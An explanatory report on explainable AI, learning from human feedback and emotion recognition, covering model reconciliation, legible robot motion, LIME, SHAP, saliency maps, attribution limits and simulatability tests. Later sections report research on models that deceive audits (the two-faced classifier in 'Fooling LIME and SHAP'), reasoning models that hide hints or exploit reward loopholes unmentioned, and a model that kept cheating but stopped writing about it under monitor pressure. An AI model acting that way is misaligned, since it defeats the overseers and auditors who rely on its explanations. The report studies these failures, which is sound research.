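# Explainable AI, human feedback and emotion recognition as ways to align machine behaviour with human expectations

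## What does it mean for a machine to behave as people expect?

Explainable AI, learning from human feedback and emotion recognition are three groups of techniques that researchers and companies propose, often together, for making machines behave as people expect. Explainable AI means giving people reasons for a system's outputs, or building systems whose workings people can understand. In human-in-the-loop learning, people give feedback by labelling, correcting, rating or comparing a system's outputs as it learns. Emotion recognition infers a person's emotional state from face, voice, body signals or text. It is part of affective computing, the design of systems that recognise, respond to or simulate emotion.

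For most of the history of computing, designers could say in advance what their machines would do. *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems* (Xu, Dainoff et al., 2021), a review that drew on about 890 papers, contrasts conventional machines, which "behave as expected by design", with AI systems, whose results may vary and which sometimes operate in situations that nobody fully anticipated. A washing machine that surprises its owner is probably broken, but a robot may surprise its user either because it is broken or because it has information the user lacks.

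### Two kinds of expectation

People predict what a machine will do using a mental model, a working idea of how it behaves. For example, a nurse may have spent a year on a ward where a robot delivers medicines from the pharmacy. Her mental model includes the robot's usual route down the main corridor, its speed and its tendency to stop for people. She uses this model to form a predictive expectation about what the robot will do, such as arrive by the main corridor about a minute after it sets off. She also has normative expectations about what the robot should do, such as bring the medicine promptly and keep clear of the beds.

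People use "expect" both for what they predict and for what they want because the two often agree, but they can differ. If the robot parks across the fire door every afternoon, the nurse can predict it perfectly and still want it to stop. Behaviour can also be surprising and good. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) gives the example of a toddler who makes an optimal chess move, which baffles onlookers because it does not fit their idea of what toddlers can do. A machine can therefore become more predictable without becoming any better, and a user's surprise is poor evidence of a fault.

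### How a machine comes to act as it does

The rest of this report uses several terms from machine learning. A trained model is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, its parameters, which a training procedure has adjusted to fit examples. Because nobody writes its rules line by line, people can't simply look them up. (A trained model is different from the mental model in the nurse's head.) A policy is the rule by which a system picks actions, such as turning left given its position, map and remaining battery. A reward is a number that scores what the system did. In reinforcement learning, the training procedure shifts the policy towards actions that have earned more reward.

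A language model assigns probabilities to what comes next in a text and writes by repeatedly choosing the next fragment. When developers train a chatbot on people's ratings, the language model is the policy, which chooses actions, and each fragment is an action. *Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence* (Lazaros, Vrahatis and Kotsiantis, 2026) describes this kind of training as turning human preferences or criticism into a reward, which is then used to optimise the policy.

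### When the robot's model and the observer's differ

Human-aware planning, a branch of AI that works mostly with explicit planners, gives the most exact account of surprise. A planner searches for the lowest-cost sequence of actions, or plan, that reaches a goal. It works from a planning model, which lists the possible facts, the actions with their conditions, effects and costs, the starting state and the goal. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) pairs the robot's planning model, Mᴿ, with the observer's approximation of it, Mᴴ, which is a mental model written in the planner's notation.

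Suppose builders closed the main corridor this morning. The robot's map records the closure, but the nurse has not heard of it. The robot goes round by the east wing, which takes four minutes instead of one. Let C(π, M) be the time a plan π takes according to model M, and Cₘᵢₙ(M) the time the fastest plan takes in that model. In the nurse's model, Mᴴ, the detour's excess time, C(π, Mᴴ) − Cₘᵢₙ(Mᴴ), is three minutes. In the robot's model the excess is zero, because the corridor route never reaches the ward and so takes infinite time. The plan is optimal in the robot's model but wasteful in the nurse's, and on this account that mismatch creates the need for an explanation.

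A planner can respond by choosing a more explicable plan, meaning one closer to what the observer's model predicts. Sreedharan and colleagues score a plan π by its distance D(π, π′) from π′, the nearest plan that the observer expects, and a smaller distance makes the plan more explicable. The distance might compare the plans' costs or count the actions they share. The method is limited in the case of the closed corridor because the nurse's model contains a plan that the robot cannot carry out, so the book treats the human's model as a fallible guide for the planner. If the distance counts shared actions, the most explicable route available might follow the main corridor up to the barrier and then turn back towards the east wing. That route would look more familiar to the nurse but deliver the medicine later.

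Model reconciliation corrects the observer's model, Mᴴ, and leaves the plan unchanged. An explanation is a set of edits to Mᴴ that reduces the excess cost of the robot's plan, and a complete explanation reduces it to zero. In the hospital example, deleting "the main corridor is open" from the nurse's picture of the starting state is enough. Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate this with Fetch, a real robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. To a person who does not know this, tucking the arm seems like a wasted step. Adding the single condition "moving requires a tucked arm" to that person's model makes the robot's plan the best one in that model as well.

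Another problem is how much to tell people. A list of every difference between the two models would be complete but far too long for a busy ward. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore search for the smallest set of edits that makes the plan optimal. But the person may later learn something that undermines such a minimal explanation. The nurse, having heard about the builders, might see the robot ride the service lift and realise that the lift would have been quicker than the east wing. The detour would look foolish again until she learned that the surgical teams reserve the lift every morning. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further truth about the robot's model can undermine it in this way. Monotonic explanations are usually longer.

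The 2017 method makes strong assumptions about the observer, namely that their model is known and in the same format as the planner's, and that they can work out optimal plans as well as the planner can. Its evaluation measured how efficiently the algorithms found explanations in benchmark problems, not whether people understood them. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports later research in which users valued some corrections more than others, even when the theory counted them as equivalent.

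### Legible and predictable motion

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes two properties that earlier robotics research had tended to treat as one. A robot's motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal expects, and legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the movement.

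The model behind both assumes that people expect efficient movement. An observer who knows the goal expects the path of lowest cost, which in simple cases is the shortest. An observer who is guessing at the goal applies Bayes' rule:

P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | goal) × P(goal)

A goal seems more likely to an observer when the path so far would be an efficient start towards it and an inefficient start towards the alternatives. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) gives the example of a robot hand reaching for a green object with a red one close by. The direct reach is predictable, but for much of its length the hand could be heading for either object. A path that curves away from the red object shows the target early, though someone who already knew the target would find the curve odd.

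Exaggerated motion helps only up to a point. In *Generating Legible Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2013) tested novice users and found that motion optimised for legibility made the robot's intent clearer as long as the planner limited how far it could stray from the expected path. Beyond that limit, people found the movement confusing and were less confident that they knew what the robot was doing. In *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan (2015) tried such motion in a physical task that people shared with a robot, and the results suggest gains in performance, trust and comfort.

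These results concern reaching and moving, where we can reasonably assume that an observer expects something like a straight line. Whole tasks are harder, as Sreedharan and colleagues point out, because the planner may have to learn what people expect. The hospital detour shows how the inference misleads when the observer's map is wrong. On the nurse's map, setting off through the east wing is an efficient way to reach that wing but a poor way to reach her ward. By Bayes' rule she should conclude that the medicine is going to somebody else, and she may well call the pharmacy to ask for another delivery.

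The vocabulary is not settled either. Dragan's "predictability" is close to what the planning literature calls "explicability". Sreedharan and colleagues use "predictability" more narrowly, to mean how few ways of finishing a plan remain once the observer has seen its beginning. A robot can be predictable in either sense without being predictable in the other.

None of these scores measures whether people approve of the behaviour. They compare behaviour with what the observer thinks will happen, so the robot that blocks the fire door every afternoon scores highly on explicability. The book does bring in normative expectations at one point. It suggests that in homes and factories, which have clear norms for how to do a task, designers can build the observer's model from those norms, but this works only if people believe that the robot follows them.

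### Three repairs for one detour

Back on the ward, each of the three technologies would treat the nurse's surprise differently. An explanation changes her model. The robot's screen shows "main corridor closed, using east wing", and tomorrow she allows four minutes. If she believes the message and it is true, her predictions improve. Researchers can test this by measuring simulatability, which is how well someone can predict a system's outputs. But the robot's map may be out of date, for example if the builders left an hour ago. Model reconciliation, as Chakraborti and colleagues define it, allows only edits that agree with the planner's model. This guarantees that the nurse ends up agreeing with the robot, even if the robot is wrong about the corridor. Sreedharan and colleagues show that the same tools can also generate deliberate lies. Even a true explanation does not answer the normative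 question if the patient needs the medicine within a minute.

Feedback changes the robot's behaviour. If a delivery earns 10 points and each minute on the road loses 1, the four-minute detour scores 6. Driving to the closed corridor and giving up after two minutes scores −2, so the policy picks the detour. The nurse, who believes a one-minute route was available, then presses the thumbs-down button, and the system counts each press as −10. The detour falls to −4, and the closed corridor becomes the better choice. Her complaint was sincere and reasonable given what she knew, but she wanted a faster delivery and instead penalised the only route that worked. Her ratings won't correct the mistake soon, because she rates only the deliveries she receives, and now none arrive. Larger systems place a reward model, trained on human judgements to score outputs, between the person and the policy, and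 this model can learn the same misunderstanding.

Feedback is the right tool when the robot's reward, rather than the nurse's model, needs correcting. For example, the nurse may know about the builders and still object to the east-wing route because it takes a rattling trolley past sleeping patients. The reward is wrong in this case because it gives no weight to noise.

Emotion recognition does not itself change the machine or the person. It tries to detect that something has gone wrong. A camera on the robot picks up raised eyebrows, a classifier labels them as surprise, and the system offers the explanation about the corridor when it is useful. *Toward Affective XAI* (Guerdan, Raymond and Gunes, 2021) proposed something close to this, using facial expressions to study how people engage with explanations. But an expression does not reveal its cause, and the nurse may have raised her eyebrows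 at her pager. If the system takes her expression as implicit feedback, a reaction that it treats as a judgement though she did not intend one, it may penalise the detour and teach the robot to try the closed corridor. The system can also miss a real problem, because a nurse who has grown used to the blocked fire door shows no surprise. These examples all assume that the classifier reads her expression correctly, and *Affective Computing for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Gunes and Churamani, 2023) warns that real encounters with robots differ significantly from the data used to train such classifiers.

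### Who proposes the three together

The three ideas have separate origins. Rosalind Picard of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in her 1997 book *Affective Computing* that computers need some ability to recognise and express emotion if they are to interact naturally with people. In *Power to the People* (2014), Saleema Amershi and colleagues argued for interactive machine learning, in which users steer a system through quick rounds of correction, and urged developers to study those users instead of treating them as a source of labels. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, started its Explainable AI programme soon afterwards to help people who work with AI systems understand them, trust them to the right degree and manage them.

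The joint claim comes from more recent writing on human-centred AI and human-machine teams, and it assumes that people and machines must understand each other to cooperate. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, places explainable design, human-in-the-loop design and emotional interaction on one research agenda, and describes systems that monitor a user's intentions and emotions while the user keeps track of the system. The van der Schaar Lab, an academic machine-learning group, makes a similar proposal but leaves out emotion. It proposes that explainable AI will show people how the machine works while the machine learns from and about people, and that this exchange will "close the loop".

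Some of the most enthusiastic advocates sell the technology. Cambridge Consultants' *Our interdisciplinary approach is propelling Human-Machine Understanding* (2023) says that people need to understand what machines are capable of and machines need to understand what people want. The firm, an engineering consultancy that belongs to Capgemini, says in the same article that it is building such machines. Shafti, who heads its human-machine understanding work, calls affective computing a key enabling component of future interfaces in the opinion piece *Affective computing*, and finds its adoption "frustratingly slow". Much of his evidence consists of possible uses and market forecasts, including one for growth of 36.5 per cent a year, but sales forecasts don't show whether the products work. He does acknowledge that the European Union's AI Act restricts emotion recognition in workplaces, which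 include hospital wards. Fraunhofer, a German organisation that does contract research for industry, makes a comparable promise in *How Affective Computing Can Help Build Trust into Technology*.

The programme has critics within human-centred AI. Xu reports computer scientist Ben Shneiderman's worry that describing AI systems as teammates or partners could mislead designers into building systems that people no longer control, and responds that humans must keep the final decision. Explanations alone will not ensure that they do. Lazaros and colleagues class explainable AI as a supporting layer, which can make a system easier to interpret or audit without giving anyone real control over it. The nurse may understand the reason for the detour and still be unable to redirect the robot.

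## How are a machine's decisions explained, and are the explanations true?

The message on the hospital robot's screen was easy to write because the robot plans its route on an explicit map, which records the corridor as closed. Many trained models contain no such record. A bank's loan model may use thousands of parameters to turn an applicant's income, debts and payment history into an approval score. No single parameter corresponds to a reason, so somebody has to construct an answer if the applicant asks why the bank turned her down.

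*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) distinguishes three qualities an explanation can have. It is plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, useful if it helps them do what they set out to do, and faithful if it reflects what actually produced the output. For example, a bank that uses a model to reject a loan application might tell the applicant that her debts are too high for her income. That explanation is plausible, and it may be useful if it prompts her to pay off a loan, but it is unfaithful if the model rejected her because of her postcode. She can tell from the bank's letter whether the explanation is plausible, but she can't tell from it whether the explanation is faithful, and usually neither can the clerk who signed it.

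### Models that people can read

One way round the problem is to build a model simple enough to be its own explanation. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for such models wherever a decision can do serious harm. Her main example predicts whether police will arrest a defendant again within two years. The CORELS algorithm derived three rules from records in Broward County, Florida. They predict arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three previous offences. The model predicts no arrest for everyone else. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use for the same purpose, uses more than 130 factors, yet Rudin reports that the two are about equally accurate on the Broward data.

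The search behind the rules is harder than the rules themselves. CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of past cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule earns its place only by cutting the error by at least one percentage point. Trying every possible list would take impossibly long, so the algorithm uses theorems to discard most of them unseen. It solved the Broward problem in under a minute.

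Rudin's case against the alternative, which is to keep a black box and attach a second model to explain it, begins with a point of logic. If the second model always agreed with the first, the bank or court could throw the first away. So the explanation must be wrong somewhere, and if it agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time, nobody knows which tenth of the explanations to disbelieve. Agreement on outputs doesn't guarantee agreement on reasons either. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in it, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may never use race directly. Age and criminal history correlate with race in the data, so a second model could reproduce the scores from race even if COMPAS had computed them from age and record. (Defendants may have a grievance in either case, but it is a different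 grievance.)

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy requires black-box models, at least for tables of data with meaningful columns. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset, whereas being able to read the models exposed faults in the data and led to significant improvements. She concedes that readable models take more expert time and computation, and that firms have little reason to sell a rule list that customers could copy onto a card.

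Her argument is strong for bail and credit. It is weaker for images, where she admits that interpretability is much harder to define, and for conversation, which is too complex for a list of three rules. A readable model can also be unacceptable. The Broward rules predict a new arrest for every 19-year-old man, even one with no previous offences, and many people will think that a court should not treat him that way. Because the rules are readable, those people can at least see what they are objecting to.

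### Approximating one decision at a time

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) instead left the black box as it was. Their method, LIME, fits a simple model, called a local surrogate, to the black box's behaviour around a single case, rather than describing the whole model.

One of their examples is a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism". To explain one verdict, LIME makes many copies of the message with words deleted at random and asks the classifier to score each copy. It then fits a linear formula that predicts those scores from which words are present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original and allowing only a handful of words into the formula. The weights on those words are the explanation. In symbols, LIME chooses the simple model g that minimises

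L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

where f is the black box, πₓ measures closeness to the case x, L adds up the squared differences between the two models' scores, weighted by closeness, and Ω penalises complexity.

The classifier was 94 per cent accurate on messages outside its training data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training messages, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The accuracy test did not reveal this fault because the test messages had the same pattern.

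Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits of LIME. If the model's behaviour is highly non-linear even near the case being explained, no linear formula will fit it, although LIME can measure and report the misfit. The components chosen for the explanation may also be unable to express what the model responds to. For example, a list of image patches can't convey that a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro" because of a tint over the whole picture.

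### Sharing out the credit

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a method that explains a model's score using Shapley values from game theory. Shapley values divide a team's winnings among its players according to what each one adds. In SHAP, the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the model's score for a given case and its average score.

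Suppose the loan model uses only income and debt, and gives a score of 0.80 to an applicant with a good income and low debt. The score would be 0.20 with neither fact, 0.50 with income alone, and 0.30 with debt alone. How much a feature adds depends on which one is included first, so SHAP calculates each feature's contribution in both orders and takes the average.

| Order | Income adds | Debt adds |
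|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 | 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30 |
| Debt first | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The two credits sum to 0.60, which is exactly the rise from 0.20 to 0.80. On their own the two facts add 0.30 and 0.10. The remaining 0.20 arises only when they occur together, and the method splits it evenly between them. For a set F of any number of features, the credit for feature i is

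φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S with i) − f(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other features, and the fraction is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

Lundberg and Lee prove that only one explanation of this additive kind has three properties together: the credits add up to the model's output, a missing feature gets no credit, and a feature's credit doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. This uniqueness is much of SHAP's appeal. Calculating the credits requires scores for applicants with some features unknown, but most models can't run with a blank where the income should be. SHAP fills the blank with values from other people's records and averages the resulting scores, often assuming that the features are independent. Some of the invented applicants are therefore unrealistic, with a bank director's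 salary and a student's overdraft, for example. The number of feature combinations also doubles with each added feature, so 20 features give more than a million, and in practice software estimates the credits from a sample. One of Lundberg and Lee's estimators is in effect LIME with different weights on the altered copies.

### Highlighted pixels and smallest changes

The usual explanation for an image classifier's decision is a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that mattered. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the score for a label such as "bird" would change if a given pixel changed slightly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes several refinements. SmoothGrad averages the maps from many noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation drops negative values as it works back through the network, which produces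 crisp outlines. GradCAM uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer, and integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one.

A saliency map shows which parts of an image a network uses, but not how it uses them. Rudin shows two maps for one photograph of a dog, one with the evidence for "Siberian husky" and the other with the evidence for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. People who are shown only the map for the correct label can't see this.

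A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. Rudin's example is a refused applicant who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. Anyone with access to the model can check this claim by resubmitting the application with the lower figure. It is harder to check whether the explanation leaves out other changes that would have reversed the decision. The same applicant might also have qualified with a different postcode, which the bank may prefer not to disclose. Rudin objects that the smallest change differs from person to person, since one applicant may find $1,000 easily while another would rather work extra hours.

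LIME, SHAP, saliency maps and counterfactuals all describe how outputs depend on inputs. Researchers can also study a network's internal representations. They record the activity of its units, search for patterns that correspond to a concept, and alter a pattern to see whether the output changes. This can reveal an intermediate step that isn't visible in the input or output, but the researcher has to interpret the pattern and may get it wrong.

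Unlike a loan model, a language model can explain its own answers in ordinary prose. The explanation may come after the answer, or before it as a chain of thought. A chain of thought can influence the answer because the model generates each piece of text from all the text before it. But the model produces these explanations the same way it produces any other text, and nothing in that process ensures that they match the computation behind the answer.

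### Maps of a network that has learned nothing

Faithfulness is difficult to test because nobody has the true explanation to compare with. Adebayo and colleagues got around this by reasoning that if a saliency map explains what a network has learned, destroying that learning should change the map.

Adebayo and colleagues used two tests to check whether maps meant to show which parts of an image influenced a network's decision depend on what the network has learned. In one, they replaced a trained network's parameters with random values, layer by layer from the output down. In the other, they shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a shoe might be labelled "shirt", and trained a network to memorise them. Its accuracy passed 95 per cent on the training images but was no better than chance on new ones. In both tests, they compared the resulting maps with those from a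 normally trained network. Plain gradients and GradCAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, and a combination of it with GradCAM, gave almost the same maps however many layers were randomised. Those maps also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained network.

Integrated gradients fell in between. The signs of its values, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the label, became unrelated to the original signs almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. But the outline of the bird remained visible, so an analyst judging by eye could have mistaken the randomised network's map for a sensible explanation.

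A map that fails these tests can't help anyone debug a network on the images in question, but passing shows only that the map depends on the network somehow, so it may still be unfaithful. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, dispute the verdict on guided backpropagation. They point out that a standard test image contains one centred object on a plain background, so even a random network may respond most to the object, and its map will match the trained network's because there is nothing else to highlight. They designed tasks in which the right map was known in advance. One network had to name a digit and ignore a shape next to it, another had to name the shape and ignore the digit, and a third saw pairs of photographs, such as an espresso beside a baboon, in which only one determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the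 relevant object and gave clearly different maps for trained and random networks.

So guided backpropagation can respond to what a network has learned. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the tests. They tried only guided backpropagation and plain gradients, on tasks they had designed so that a trained network would respond differently from a random one, and the two methods did equally well. The earlier finding still holds for an ordinary photograph of one bird, where a crisp outline of the bird is no evidence that the network has learned anything about birds.

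### A model that behaves while somebody is checking

Adebayo and colleagues assumed that nobody was trying to cheat. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagined a firm that wants to use a racist classifier and must first let a regulator examine it. LIME and SHAP both question a model about altered copies of real records, and many of the copies look like no real person. Slack and colleagues trained a detector to tell the two apart and built a model with two faces:

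e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real record, and ψ(x) otherwise

Here f decides by race or sex alone, and ψ by something harmless. Real people meet f, and the explanation software mostly meets ψ.

They tested this on three datasets: 6,172 defendants from Broward County, 1,994 American communities with their crime rates, and 1,000 German loan applicants. LIME ranked the harmless feature first for every test case in the two crime datasets and for 91 per cent of the loan applicants. In one defendant's explanation, the weight on race went from −0.42 to zero, and the 0.42 shifted to the harmless feature. SHAP was harder to fool. The trick removed the sensitive feature from first place for all of the communities, 84 per cent of the defendants and 85 per cent of the loan applicants, but when ψ used two harmless features, the figures fell to 71 per cent for communities and 67 per cent for defendants.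 Disguising the model from SHAP also reduced the firm's discrimination, because the two-faced model agreed with f on only 75 to 91 per cent of real records, depending on the dataset.

The experiment shows that a clean report from either tool can't be relied on when the model's maker has a motive to deceive. It doesn't show that the tools misdescribe models built without intent to deceive. The attack also needs a good detector, since LIME became vulnerable only once the detector was fairly accurate, and a disguise made for LIME did not work against SHAP. Slack and colleagues left gradient-based methods for later study. The disguised model still discriminates against real people, so a regulator who compares its decisions on real records by race will find the discrimination without using an explanation tool.

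### What a feature score leaves open

Explanations can also mislead when everyone is honest and the arithmetic is right. In the worked example, income received a credit of 0.40. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that we cannot conclude from this that a slightly higher income would raise the score further, or from a credit of zero that a feature makes no difference.

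Their theorem covers any method that meets two conditions. The credits it assigns to features must add up to the difference between the case's score and the average score ("completeness"). When a model simply adds up separate effects, the method must credit each feature as though it stood alone ("linearity"). SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions. A model with a single feature shows the main idea of the proof. Suppose a bank scores applicants on income alone, and one applicant scores 0.70 when the average is 0.50. Completeness requires the credit for income to be 0.20, whether the score rises, falls or stays flat as income changes near hers, as long as the rest of the curve keeps the average at 0.50. The credit is the same for all these models, so she can't tell from it which one the bank uses.

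The formal statement treats the user as somebody running a test. She wants to know, for instance, whether the score rises or falls with income near her own. Specificity is the chance that she correctly says "rises" when it does, and sensitivity the chance that she correctly says "falls" when it does, each taken for the least favourable model. For any way of reading the credits,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

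Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches that limit. The theorem assumes that the bank's model could be any member of a fairly rich family, such as ordinary neural networks, and that some of the comparison data lie away from the applicant. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers inferred from Shapley values near zero that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival, an inference that is generally invalid.

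A worst case over all possible models might never arise with real ones, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether explanation methods could show if the output rose or fell as one feature changed, and if it was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

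The result has limits. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour exactly. For a small enough change, the gradient reliably predicts the effect. And anyone who can query the model can change the feature and look at the output, without needing an attribution. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries would be enough to test whether a 5 per cent change in ten features moves the output by more than 1 per cent, with no false alarms and over 90 per cent of real effects detected, provided the output can't jump too abruptly. The theorem also doesn't undermine SHAP as a fair division of the 0.60, only the mistaken use of that division to forecast the model's behaviour.

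*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint, claims that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. Suppose the bank records both salary and job grade, which carry nearly the same information. One training run may produce a model that relies mainly on salary, and the next an equally accurate model that relies mainly on grade. A faithful ranking would have to change when the bank retrains, so a ranking that stayed the same would be wrong about one of the models. An explanation can avoid this problem by leaving the order of the two features undecided. The core proof is four lines long, and the preprint includes a computer-checked version. The check confirms that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but a bank would still have to find out whether its own features meet them.

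### Hints that chains of thought leave out

Language models can write out their reasons, but those reasons may omit what influenced the answer. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, either preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always (A) or accompanied by a remark that the user favoured some option. The models often followed the bias and wrote a chain of thought that justified the wrong option on other grounds. Over 13 reasoning tasks, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points, and the explanations systematically failed to mention the pattern or the remark. On questions about social stereotypes, the models defended stereotyped answers without acknowledging the stereotype.

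Those models are long obsolete, and developers have since trained "reasoning models" that write at length before they answer. Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* repeated the test on two of them. The researchers asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark from a professor or an answer hidden in metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's did so 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39 per cent. They also trained models by reinforcement learning in six settings where a loophole earned reward for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the loophole on more than 99 per cent of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2 per cent of their chains of thought.

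Newer models still produce the same kind of failure. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 a dilemma about a car that would kill four men if it went straight and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. Both choices would have killed the men, so the principle evidently did not determine the model's decision.

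Mayne and colleagues nevertheless think that the earlier tests are too pessimistic, because planted hints and reasoning errors show explanations at their worst. As models improve, such tests mislead them less often and so detect fewer unfaithful explanations, but this does not show that the explanations have become faithful. They note that Anthropic admitted in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it had no viable dedicated evaluation of faithfulness. They propose instead measuring how much an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. By that measure, the self-explanations of all 18 models they tested were informative, although between 5 and 15 per cent were highly misleading.

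This is a direct reply to Rudin's complaint that an explanation which is wrong a tenth of the time can't earn trust. Whether it succeeds depends on whether the reader can test the explanation. A developer who suspects a fault can do so, as Ribeiro and colleagues could by deleting the word "Posting". A judge who reads one explanation of one risk score has no second case to try, so she can't tell whether that explanation is among the misleading tenth.

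### Reading the reasoning for signs of trouble

AI developers mostly want chains of thought as leads to possible misbehaviour. A model that is about to cheat on a task may write out its plan first, and a monitor, usually another language model, can read the text and flag it. Monitorability is the degree to which this works. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak and colleagues, a large group from several AI companies and research institutes, described it as a new opportunity, but a fragile one, because changes in how developers train models could destroy it.

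In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a monitor to catch a model cheating on programming tasks. The model had often written that it would cheat before doing so. The researchers then penalised it during training for writing such thoughts. With enough of this training, the model still cheated but no longer wrote about it.

Models can use a hint in a file's metadata without mentioning it, perhaps because the hint takes no working out. But Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that if misbehaviour is too difficult for a model to carry out without writing intermediate steps, those steps have to appear in some form. In their experiments, models struggled to complete such tasks while evading a monitor. In evaluations published in December 2025, OpenAI also found that monitors do better when they can read the reasoning than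 when they see only actions and final answers, and that longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor.

Both arguments depend on models continuing to need to write out their reasoning. A more capable model may do internally what an older one had to write down, leaving less to read for the same task. In September 2026 OpenAI stated that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. A developer that relies on a monitor therefore has to test it again on every new model, since a good result on the last one may no longer hold.

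## Do explanations let people predict what a machine will do?

Someone who understands a machine should be able to predict what it will do in cases they have not seen. Simulatability tests measure this directly by checking whether an explanation improves a reader's predictions. They do not check whether the explanation matches the computation inside the system.

In the usual test, a person sees one case with the system's answer and predicts its answer to a related case, first without the system's explanation and then with it. Suppose a trainee at the bank learns that the loan model refused an applicant who earns £30,000 and owes £12,000. He predicts that it would still refuse her if she owed £6,000. Then he reads the explanation, "her debts exceed a third of her income", and changes his prediction to approval. The explanation has helped him if the model does approve her, but it has misled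 him if the model refuses her again because it was relying on her postcode.

The first round matters because many answers are easy to guess. Anyone who knows that banks dislike debt may predict most of the loan model's decisions without help, so high accuracy with an explanation proves little by itself. The difference between the two rounds is the simulatability gain. Mayne and colleagues divide it by the room that was left for improvement:

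normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise readers' accuracy from 0.70 to 0.80, they remove a third of the errors, and the normalised gain is 0.10 / 0.30, or about 0.33. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means readers did better without them. The score can make small improvements on easy tasks look large. A rise from 0.95 to 0.97 scores 0.40, more than a rise from 0.60 to 0.75, so the raw accuracies are useful as well.

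### Tests before 2025

In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested five kinds of explanation on people, using classifiers for text and tabular data. They found few clear benefits. LIME helped people predict a classifier's decisions on tabular data, and explanations that compared a case with a typical example helped people predict what the classifier would decide when the case was changed. People's ratings of the explanations did not predict which ones had helped them.

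*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, tested readable models of the kind Rudin recommends. People estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model used either two or eight features, and its formula was either visible or hidden. People who saw the two-feature formula were best at predicting the model's output. But people who saw the formula were worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information to absorb. Being able to predict a model's output therefore doesn't ensure that people will notice when it is wrong.

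Yanda Chen and colleagues applied the test to language models in *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2024). If a model says that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, a reader will infer that it would also say that penguins can fly. The researchers counted how often such inferences matched the model's answers. The inferences were often wrong for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the explanations that people found more plausible were no more reliable.

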